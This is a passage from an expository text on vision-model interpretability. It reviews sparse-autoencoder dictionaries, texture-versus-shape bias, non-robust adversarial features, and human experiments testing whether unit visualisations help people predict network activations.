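In the standard form given by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the loss is

L = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ) ].

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total activation of the features, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than the layer has units could rebuild x perfectly in countless ways. In the example above, the three arrows add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals both w₁ and 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Both versions have zero error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training pushes toward the first, which has only one active feature.

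The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate every feature it finds. For an input that contains only the first feature, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

The loss doesn't measure whether people can understand the result. Researchers hope that the network uses the same directions that rebuild its activations with the fewest directions at a time, and that these will make sense to people.

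### What the method found in InceptionV1

Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1 that Olah's group had studied, up to mixed3b, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the layer. Most positions in an image show background and produce weak activations, so Gorton sampled strong activations more often. The training used five billion activations in total.

The curve detectors were a natural test because so much was already known about them. Gorton tested the new features on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata had used. Some features closely matched the known units, and others filled gaps in the family of ten. These additional detectors exist only as combinations of units, so someone examining the layer one unit at a time would never have found them.

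The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units. They split one early unit, which Olah's group could not categorise, into features for brightness changes at various angles, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. They also split a boundary unit in mixed3b, which responded more strongly when one side was fur, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

A unit that responds to curves at two very different angles gave a messier result. Its three main components were one detector for each curve and a leftover detector that responded to both. Gorton suspected the leftover detector was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the leftover detector weakened and the two single-curve detectors grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses. If the double response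 comes from a continuous code for angle, as the later analysis of the curve loop suggests for some units, there may not be two separate features to recover.

The new curve detectors are the best supported of these results, because testing them on drawn curves leaves little to judgment. The other results are examples, which Gorton considers representative but does not try to show are so systematically. Gorton calls the paper a very early report. It covers only layers well before mixed4e, so it leaves open whether a dictionary would separate the cats from the cars in 4e:55.

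### Larger dictionaries for a newer model

Researchers have since applied the method to much more capable vision models. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, which cuts an image into small patches and represents each patch by 768 numbers. The dictionary accounts for more than 88% of the variation in the activations with only eight features active at a time.

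Few people would have guessed some of the features. For many ImageNet classes, one of the three most important features for classification is active everywhere except on the object. In a photograph of a rabbit, it is active in the surroundings, but when Fel and colleagues masked the rabbit, that activation vanished. The feature therefore seems to mean roughly "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here". A person who looked only at where it fires would mistake it for a background detector.

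Features that help estimate depth fall into three main groups, which respond to converging lines, shadows and abrupt changes in fine detail. Fel and colleagues relate the last group to the high-low frequency detectors. If they are right, a network with a different design, trained without labels, has a feature similar to one in an early layer of InceptionV1.

The circuits program hoped for discoveries like these, and they come from a model that nobody could examine unit by unit. It is much less clear whether a dictionary makes such a model understandable.

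### Dictionaries that change from run to run

As Karl Li found, a second training run on the same activations can produce a different dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how different. They paired each direction in one dictionary with a direction in the other, chose the pairing that made the match as good as possible, and averaged the cosine similarities:

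stability = (1/m) Σ dⱼ · d′ₚ₍ⱼ₎,

where p(j) is the partner of direction j. Identical dictionaries score 1, and dictionaries whose paired directions are all at right angles score 0. The table shows their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 features. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are older methods, related to the factorisation that revealed the two groups of inputs to the high-low frequency detectors.

| Method | Variation explained | Stability |
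|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder with the standard penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The score is an average, so a value near 0.5 could mean that roughly half the concepts survive a new run and half are replaced, as *Archetypal SAE* interprets it, or that every direction has shifted by about 60 degrees. In either case, a person who learned concepts from one run of the TopK autoencoder could not count on finding them in the next.

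The last row of the table shows the proposed remedy. An archetypal autoencoder may only use directions that are weighted averages of real activations. The relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. It rebuilds the activations almost as well as TopK and is as stable as the older methods. But stability alone is weak evidence, because a dictionary tied to a fixed set of points will come out much the same each time, whether or not those points correspond to anything the network uses.

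So the researchers also made collages of four objects each and checked whether the dictionary had a separate feature for every kind of object. On DINOv2 the relaxed archetypal version was right 94% of the time, compared with 81% for TopK, 83% for semi-NMF and 80% for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation. The gap is larger than it looks, because the collages drew on between 9 and 20 kinds of object, so a feature that never fired would already be right 56% to 80% of the time. At least for objects pasted side by side, the constrained autoencoder does far better than the ordinary one, which does no better than much simpler methods.

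### Concepts that split as the dictionary grows

The dictionary size a researcher chooses affects which concepts appear. In a larger dictionary, a feature for a striped belly may split into one for stripes and one for bellies. A general feature may also fail to respond to some of its cases because more specialised features have taken them over. Gorton's fur boundary could be an example of cleaning up or of splitting, and we cannot tell which from the autoencoder's loss.

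Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features against labels that people had given to photographs of birds and everyday scenes. For each label they found the features that fired on the right photographs. Then they used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Their score is

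score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed),

where each Δ is the average change in whether the matching features are active. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 40% of the pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

With a TopK autoencoder on CLIP's representations of birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, up to 2,048 features. But the score on edited photographs peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Many features in the larger dictionaries therefore correlated with the labelled property in ordinary photographs without responding to the property itself. Splitting may be part of the reason, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

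Not every design had this problem. On the birds, scores held fairly steady as the dictionary grew for an autoencoder that learns a separate threshold for each feature. On everyday scenes, scores kept improving up to 2,048 features for an autoencoder with nested dictionaries, in which a small set of features must work alone before a larger set adds detail, although its scores were lower overall. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. They also found that groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features. Splitting is therefore less of a problem for someone who studies related features together. It also isn't always a fault, since a student of birds may well want the finer categories.

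### What the dictionary leaves out

The 32,000 features for DINOv2 leave up to 12% of the variation unexplained. Better figures are possible, which partly answers this criticism. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) reports a reconstruction score of 0.942 on a version of DINOv2, with 12 active features per patch.

Even a small remainder can contain many missed features, because the loss is an average. Leaving out a feature that appears on one patch in 10,000 adds one hundredth as much to the error as leaving out an equally strong one that appears on one in 100. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and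 the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, nearly all of them the most common ones. This seriously limits what people can learn from a dictionary, because rare concepts are the ones they are least likely to know already.

The test was severe, with 32 features per dimension, and nobody knows how many features a real layer holds. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the method can succeed. But in the same easier test, another design explained about two thirds of the variation while finding only 3 of the 3,200 features, so a good reconstruction does not show that the directions are the true ones.

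### Comparisons with random and simple methods

The most awkward result is that dictionaries that had hardly learned any directions scored about as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models but froze some of their parts at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model.

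This could mean that ordinary dictionaries are little better than random ones, or that the tests are too easy. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests are too easy to show that a dictionary is good. Klotz and colleagues' results on vision models fit this view. Several existing measures barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, whereas the score on edited photographs was almost zero for the untrained ones. But their control was completely untrained, so it was easier to beat than the partly trained controls. The same score for an autoencoder with frozen directions would be more informative.

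Autoencoders clearly beat PCA at rebuilding activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave both methods 64 coefficients for each input to a language model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoder left 25% of the relevant variation unexplained. PCA left 69% with a fixed set of directions and 59% with the best 64 directions for each input. We should expect some advantage, since the autoencoder has many more features to choose from than PCA has directions.

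A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, works better than a dictionary for finding a concept that already has a name. When Klotz and colleagues trained probes for each bird property and each kind of object, the probes outperformed every dictionary by a wide margin. But a probe can find only what someone has labelled. The argument for dictionaries is that they can also find concepts nobody would have thought to label, such as DINOv2's "not here" features.

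### Are the features legible?

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with a language model in place of a person. The model read captions of image patches along with a feature's activations, wrote a description of the feature, and used the description to predict activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variation. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this one or with each other.

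The low scores may exaggerate the problem for two reasons. First, the captions described the squares of a four-by-four grid and left out much of what each square showed, so a clear visual feature could still score poorly. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge this, though a small survey of people gave results broadly in line with the language model's. Second, many of the autoencoders were hardly sparse. The standard ones had about half their features active at once, and the TopK ones about a fifth. A design with under 1% active had the best score, 0.43, and never scored below 0.27. Even so, a correlation of 0.43 is much lower than the word "legible" suggests.

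Concepts may not be directions at all. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found that the dictionary's directions in DINOv2 cluster more than random ones would, whereas the simplest form of superposition predicts that they spread out. Some pairs point in almost opposite directions and represent opposites, such as black and white shirts. Fel and colleagues propose that each image patch is represented as a sum of blends, such as a blend of animals that is partly rabbit, a blend of colours that is partly brown and a blend of textures that is partly fluffy. On this view, a concept is a landmark or a region, and moving further along a direction eventually leads away from it. As evidence, they report that blends of only about ten landmarks per image reconstructed its patches as well as a sparse autoencoder did.

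Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same signs. If the proposal is right, the activations of a single layer generally fit many sets of blends equally well, so a dictionary trained on that layer alone might not find the set the network uses. They suggest looking at the earlier layers and at how the network combines them, which is close to what the circuits program set out to do with weights.

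## Patterns that help a network and that people cannot see

A dictionary of cleaner directions helps a student only if those directions correspond to something a person can notice. While Olah's group catalogued curves and dog heads, other researchers gathered evidence that much of image classifiers' accuracy comes from surface texture and from patterns too faint to see. Olah and colleagues studied curves partly in the hope of answering these findings.

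### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which gives a photograph the fine patterns of another image while keeping its outlines roughly in place. One resulting image shows a cat covered in elephant skin. People see a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gave "Indian elephant" the highest probability, 64%.

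Ten people looked at 1,280 such images, each for a fraction of a second, and clicked one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same images. The score ignores answers that match neither object:

shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
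| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

So the design in which Olah's group found dog heads and car windows mostly gave the texture answer.

Texture may be enough to label ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that process an image only in small patches and cannot learn how distant patches fit together. With patches of nine by nine pixels, such a network had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

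To find out whether the preference came from the design or from the photographs, the team gave every ImageNet photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these images gave the shape answer 81% of the time, up from 22%. It was also more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, though its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 82.6%. The design can therefore learn shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to make it do so.

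### Doubts about the test

Later work has weakened the conclusion that networks rely mainly on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the borrowed textures also carry colour and pieces of outline, and fill the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised images did.

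The score itself can also be misleading. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose among all their labels, the networks named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither.

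Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. After they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. After they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the contours of parts. But by their own measures, this kind of smoothing removes only about half of the texture, while the shuffling removes more than four fifths of the shape, so the comparison favours their conclusion. The difference between people and the network on shuffled images is better supported, although a modern training recipe narrowed it by raising the ResNet-50's figure to 62%.

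### Shape preference in newer models

Scores on the original test now depend heavily on the kind of model. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report 20% to 40% for typical networks, about the same as in 2018. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured 53% to 74% for models that answer questions about images in words, and found that rewording the question could move the score only between 49% and 72%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for a very large classifier. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports 92% to 99% for three image generators used as classifiers, so a few models have already reached the human range on this test.

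Lu and colleagues made an ordinary ResNet-50 rely more on shape by imitating infant vision early in training. The images began blurred, low-contrast and washed-out, then sharpened on a schedule that compressed 25 years of human visual development. On 1.5 million photographs, the version tuned most strongly for shape scored 90% on reliance on shape, up from 34%. A milder version scored 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (65.0% against 63.0%).

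A network can score highly and still not recognise shapes as people do. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose elements together form a large, simple shape that people spot easily. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 9% of the scenes, one trained on stylised images in 14%, and their own best version in 36%.

Current models also differ from people in how much they follow coarse or fine detail. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the coarse detail of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object shown in the coarse detail 79.5% of the time. Two Gemma-4 models did so 42% and 44% of the time, and two models from other families 56% and 60%.

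People can still understand a network that relies on texture, because they can see textures such as elephant skin. They might even gain a useful skill by learning to pay attention to texture. Patterns that nobody can see are a harder problem.

### A training set with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these changes often alter patterns that help to classify photographs. Many researchers had regarded the misclassifications as flaws in the network.

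Their definitions treat a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if this remains true after the most damaging change δ from a permitted set of small changes:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a peculiar training set:

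1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class, say cat.
3. Change the pixels very slightly until the classifier labels the image "cat". A person still sees a dog.
4. Store the image with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

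The new class was random in one version of the dataset and followed a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every dog a cat. A network that learned from the visible content of the fixed-rule version would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
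| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet has fewer and broader classes than the full ImageNet. On both datasets, the new networks learned to classify ordinary photographs, even though a person would consider every example they were trained on mislabelled.

### A thousand faint pixels

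A small calculation shows how a pattern can be reliable but invisible. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels. Each pixel has an average value of +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the class from the sign of a single pixel is right only 54% of the time.

The sum of the pixels, however, averages +100 for one class and −100 for the other. Its standard deviation is √1000, or about 31.6, because independent noise partly cancels. Each class's average is therefore about 3.2 standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the sum gives the right class more than 99.9% of the time.

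Subtracting 0.2 from every pixel of an image in the positive class changes each pixel by only a fifth of its noise, but it lowers the average sum from +100 to −100, making the image statistically identical to one from the other class. Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect, because they would typically move the sum by only about 6.

The example also explains the strange training set. A second network trained on the shifted images, labeled as the negative class, learns that a negative sum means the negative class, which is also the right rule for ordinary images.

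The image could also contain one visible pixel, with an average of +2 or −2 depending on the class and the same noise as the faint pixels. That pixel alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time, and a shift of 0.2 hardly changes its accuracy. The best combination of all 1,001 pixels is right 99.99% of the time and gives each faint pixel one twentieth of the visible pixel's weight. A researcher who read only the largest weight would describe the visible pixel correctly but miss the thousand small weights, which together classify better than that pixel does. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their curve circuits contain many small weights they don't understand, so they can't rule out something similar there.

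### What the critics found

In August 2019, *Distill* published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), organised by Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert. It reports that two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, began as sceptics, independently rebuilt the mislabelled training sets and got the same effect. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about how to interpret the effect.

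Goh tested whether the tiny changes add a little of some visible feature. He found that this contributes slightly to the result with random labels, but saw no sign of it with the fixed rule. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about ordinary photographs, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agrees and says it never claimed otherwise.

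Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes. In the original team's explanation, a mediocre network may call a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, and a second network then learns to associate green with frogs. But people can see a green background, so learning from labels that look wrong does not by itself show that a feature is invisible. The case for invisibility depends on how small the pixel changes were.

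Fragility and illegibility are also different properties, although Ilyas and colleagues tend to treat them together. Curve detectors are fragile, yet people can describe them. Goh described "contaminated" features, which are also fragile because they mix a robust, useful signal with useless, fragile noise. Contamination can't explain the fixed-rule result, however, because the small changes would reverse only the noise, and the network would learn to attach the useful signal to the wrong label.

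*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival account, which attributes adversarial examples to superposition, the overlap between features that share units. This would suit the circuits program, since people could still be able to understand all the overlapping features. But overlap alone doesn't obviously explain why a second network can learn from the altered images to classify ordinary photographs. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. Training a network to resist small changes makes it drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In artificial data with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

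It is less clear whether the invisible patterns amount to knowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether they remain useful when networks learn from something other than labels. According to the summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), they don't, so they look more like shortcuts to the labels than facts about objects.

Patterns that people cannot see do recur across networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that design. Recurrence across networks is therefore an imperfect way to choose which concepts to teach people.

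### Features of robustly trained networks

Robust training searches for the most damaging small change to each image and trains the network on the changed version. In the example with 1,001 pixels, changes of up to 0.2 make the faint pixels misleading, so the network does best by ignoring them, even though its accuracy is then only 97.7%.

Networks trained to resist adversarial examples learn features that look more natural to people. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that these features can be visualised directly, without the penalties that keep ordinary feature visualisations from turning into static. It also reports that the resulting pictures are easier to understand than those from standard networks, even when the penalties are used for the standard networks.

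Ilyas and colleagues argue that the penalties used in feature visualisation hide patterns that standard networks use. If so, some of the static in an unpenalised picture accurately shows what the unit responds to, and a penalised picture shows only the part of the unit's behaviour that people can recognise. In their view, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on non-robust features, so the remedy has to begin with training.

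### Telling a texture detector from an object detector

The circuits researchers reply by pointing to the weights. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and an object detector. Both detectors can fire on the same photographs, but their weights differ.

Suppose a unit gives windows a weight of 1 in the top half of its field and wheels a weight of 1 in the bottom half, and zero elsewhere. An upright car then scores 2 and an upside-down car scores 0. A unit that gave both parts a weight of 1 everywhere would score 2 for either car, or for the same parts in any other arrangement. The car unit in InceptionV1 resembles the first unit, and the dog-head circuit also depends on where the parts are.

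This refutes the view that networks detect only texture, but it doesn't show how much the final label depends on the object detectors. InceptionV1 can contain a reliable car detector and still choose the label that matches the texture most of the time, if the texture evidence outweighs the detector's output in the last layers. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that deep layers contained shape information that the classification did not consistently use.

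### How much of the performance is legible

The best recent measurements come from medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment with random new labels on five collections of small images, and trained robust networks for comparison. The table gives their results for tissue samples, with accuracy averaged over the classes.

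| Network | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Robust training | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Non-robust features only | 59.2% | Not much above chance |

Guessing would give 11% accuracy. Across the five collections, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on ordinary images by between 2 and 12 percentage points. On images with added blur, noise or altered contrast, the robust networks did better in four of the five collections. These figures are rough because the images were only 32 pixels wide and the slight leakage that Goh described is possible with the random labels.

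These accuracies can't be read as each kind of feature's share of the network's performance. Non-robust features alone reach 59%, robust features alone 76%, and both together 89%, because the two kinds carry much of the same information. The accuracy a network loses without a set of features also differs from the accuracy it retains with only that set. Robustness is also not the same as legibility to people. None of these studies made a direct measurement, which would keep only the features whose descriptions people had tested and see how much accuracy remained.

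More capable models don't seem to be easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people who tried to locate or describe features from six vision models. The features of four general-purpose models, including DINOv3 and CLIP, were harder to interpret than those of comparable models trained on labels, and interpretability did not track performance on any benchmark. This counts against Olah's guess that concepts become cleaner as networks approach human ability. However, the study extracted its features with sparse autoencoders, which may explain some of the difference.

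A person could therefore learn every feature of a classifier that people can see and still be less accurate than the classifier. Robustly trained networks may be better to learn from, because their features are easier to see and they stay accurate under more changes to the image. But a person who learned from such a network would learn a different and often less accurate way of doing the task.

People may still be able to see some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers had given to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of the images. Other patterns may be easy to understand but impossible to use by eye. For example, people can understand the rule "add up the thousand pixels" but need a computer to apply it.

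## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its pictures?

The people who called InceptionV1's units understandable had spent thousands of hours looking at pictures of them. In 2020, a group at the University of Tübingen began testing whether other people could learn anything from the same pictures. Most later experiments have used the group's task or a variation of it.

### Matching photographs to a unit

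One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other shows nine that activate it as little as possible. Two new photographs appear in the middle, and the participant has to pick the one that strongly activates the unit. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, gave this task to ten people, using units from many layers of InceptionV1. The reference images were either feature visualisations, made with the method of Olah's group, or photographs from the dataset. A control condition had no reference images. People were right 82% of the time with the visualisations, 92% with the photographs, and about half the time in the control condition. With photographs they were also more confident and answered almost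 four seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them.

Both scores are high. If someone knows the answer in a share k of the trials and tosses a coin in the rest, their accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2,

so 82% corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials and 92% to knowing it in 84%.

A second experiment, with 23 people, compared participants who knew about convolutional networks or feature visualisation with participants who didn't. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, although groups this small could hide a modest difference. Participants again did better with photographs, scoring 91% against 72% with visualisations. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a visualisation. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether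 Olah's group had published only its clearest pictures. In the first experiment, participants did slightly better on units hand-picked for their clear visualisations than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant.

The photographs had an advantage because the two images in the middle were also photographs. A person can match one picture of a spaniel to another without working out whether the unit responds to the ears, the fur or the grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that a test should use natural images because people want to know how units behave on them. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to predict a classifier's behaviour, but a matching task hardly tests the main argument for synthetic images, which was that they separate what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause.

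### Covering part of the image

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports the group's next experiment, which tested whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. The researchers took photographs that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a plain square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes, not to the whole head, should see at once which square reduces the activation more.

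The researchers recruited 323 people online and kept data from those who passed attention checks, 50 for each kind of reference image. The two lead researchers also did every trial. The table shows the online participants' results alongside those of the first matching experiment.

| Reference images | Matching photographs (2020) | Covered photographs (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | 60% |
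| Feature visualisations | 82% | 67% |
| Dataset examples | 92% | 66–67% |
| Five dataset examples and four visualisations | Not tested | 66–67% |
| Dataset examples, blurred except for the key patch | Not tested | 66–67% |

All four kinds of picture helped a little, and none helped significantly more than another. Even without pictures, people were right 60% of the time, probably because some parts of a photograph look more important than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer region. With pictures, people did only about four points better than these simple rules. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did between one and six points better than the online participants.

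This is good evidence against the claim that visualisations give people special insight into causes, at least in the few seconds participants took. It is weaker evidence that people failed to understand the units. The square was always 90 pixels wide, and may often have covered several candidate causes at once or only part of the real one. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some of the low score comes from trials in which the difference was small. Performance was high for one unit that apparently responds to yellow and black, but close to guessing for many others.

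### Bigger and newer networks

A larger and newer network than InceptionV1 might be easier to read. It has more units, so each might mix fewer features. It also tends to make decisions more like a person's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by running the matching task on 767 units from nine models. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled ones. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 judged each unit.

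People scored about 80% on every model when shown dataset examples. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no visible effect on how well people predicted the units. Dataset examples helped people more than feature visualisations did on every network where the researchers compared the two, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. That network's visualisations look more natural and, as expected, were more informative than the ordinary ResNet-50's, but its dataset examples were far more informative still.

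The most damaging result is that people did much worse when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder. In the standard version, the two photographs in the middle come from the very ends of the unit's activation range. For two of the models, they instead took the strong photograph from around the 99th percentile and the weak one from a correspondingly less extreme point. Only about one image in a hundred activates the unit more than that strong photograph does, yet accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and nearly to chance with feature visualisations. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people had predicted well in the standard version were not reliably predictable in the harder ones.

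The harder task would be unfair if a unit's moderate activations had a different cause from its strongest ones. The researchers looked for a separate peak at the top of the activations and found that the distribution tapers off smoothly instead. A separate cause is therefore less likely, but still possible. Either way, someone who has seen only the images that activate a unit most strongly knows much less about it than one would infer from the 80%. Cammarata avoided this problem with the curve detector by drawing images from every level of activation, but the tests never showed participants such a set.

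### A program in place of the participants

Testing people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running the test on all of the roughly 7,000 units they counted in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. Several groups have therefore tried to automate the task.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a measure of image similarity to choose between the two photographs. Its choices agreed moderately well with people's in the early layers of a ResNet-50 and less well later on. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, did much better with a newer measure, which its makers had adjusted to match human judgments of similarity. For each photograph q in the middle, the program computes

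Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong images − average similarity to the weak images.

The probability it gives to the right answer is

p = σ(α[Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)]),

where q₊ is the photograph that really does activate the unit more, q₋ is the other one, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. The constant α sets how confident the program is, and the researchers chose it using 5% of the units that people had already judged. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

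These scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for single units. Because each human score is based on about 30 answers, even a perfect program could have reached only about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the 42 units it rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each of two networks, and tested them on 236 new people. People did best on the units rated easy and worst on those rated hard, with randomly chosen units in between.

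Researchers used the program to compare 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1, the network in which Olah's group found its curves and dog heads, was the most legible by this measure, so the same effort may well reveal less in other networks. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have less legible units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between models came from the proportion of nearly unreadable units.

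Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked one ResNet-50 through its training. Its units scored above chance before training began, apparently because many responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the photographs, then declined for the rest of training while the network's accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and plain shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to understand. If so, the units that are easiest to understand would also be the least informative, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to learn from a network.

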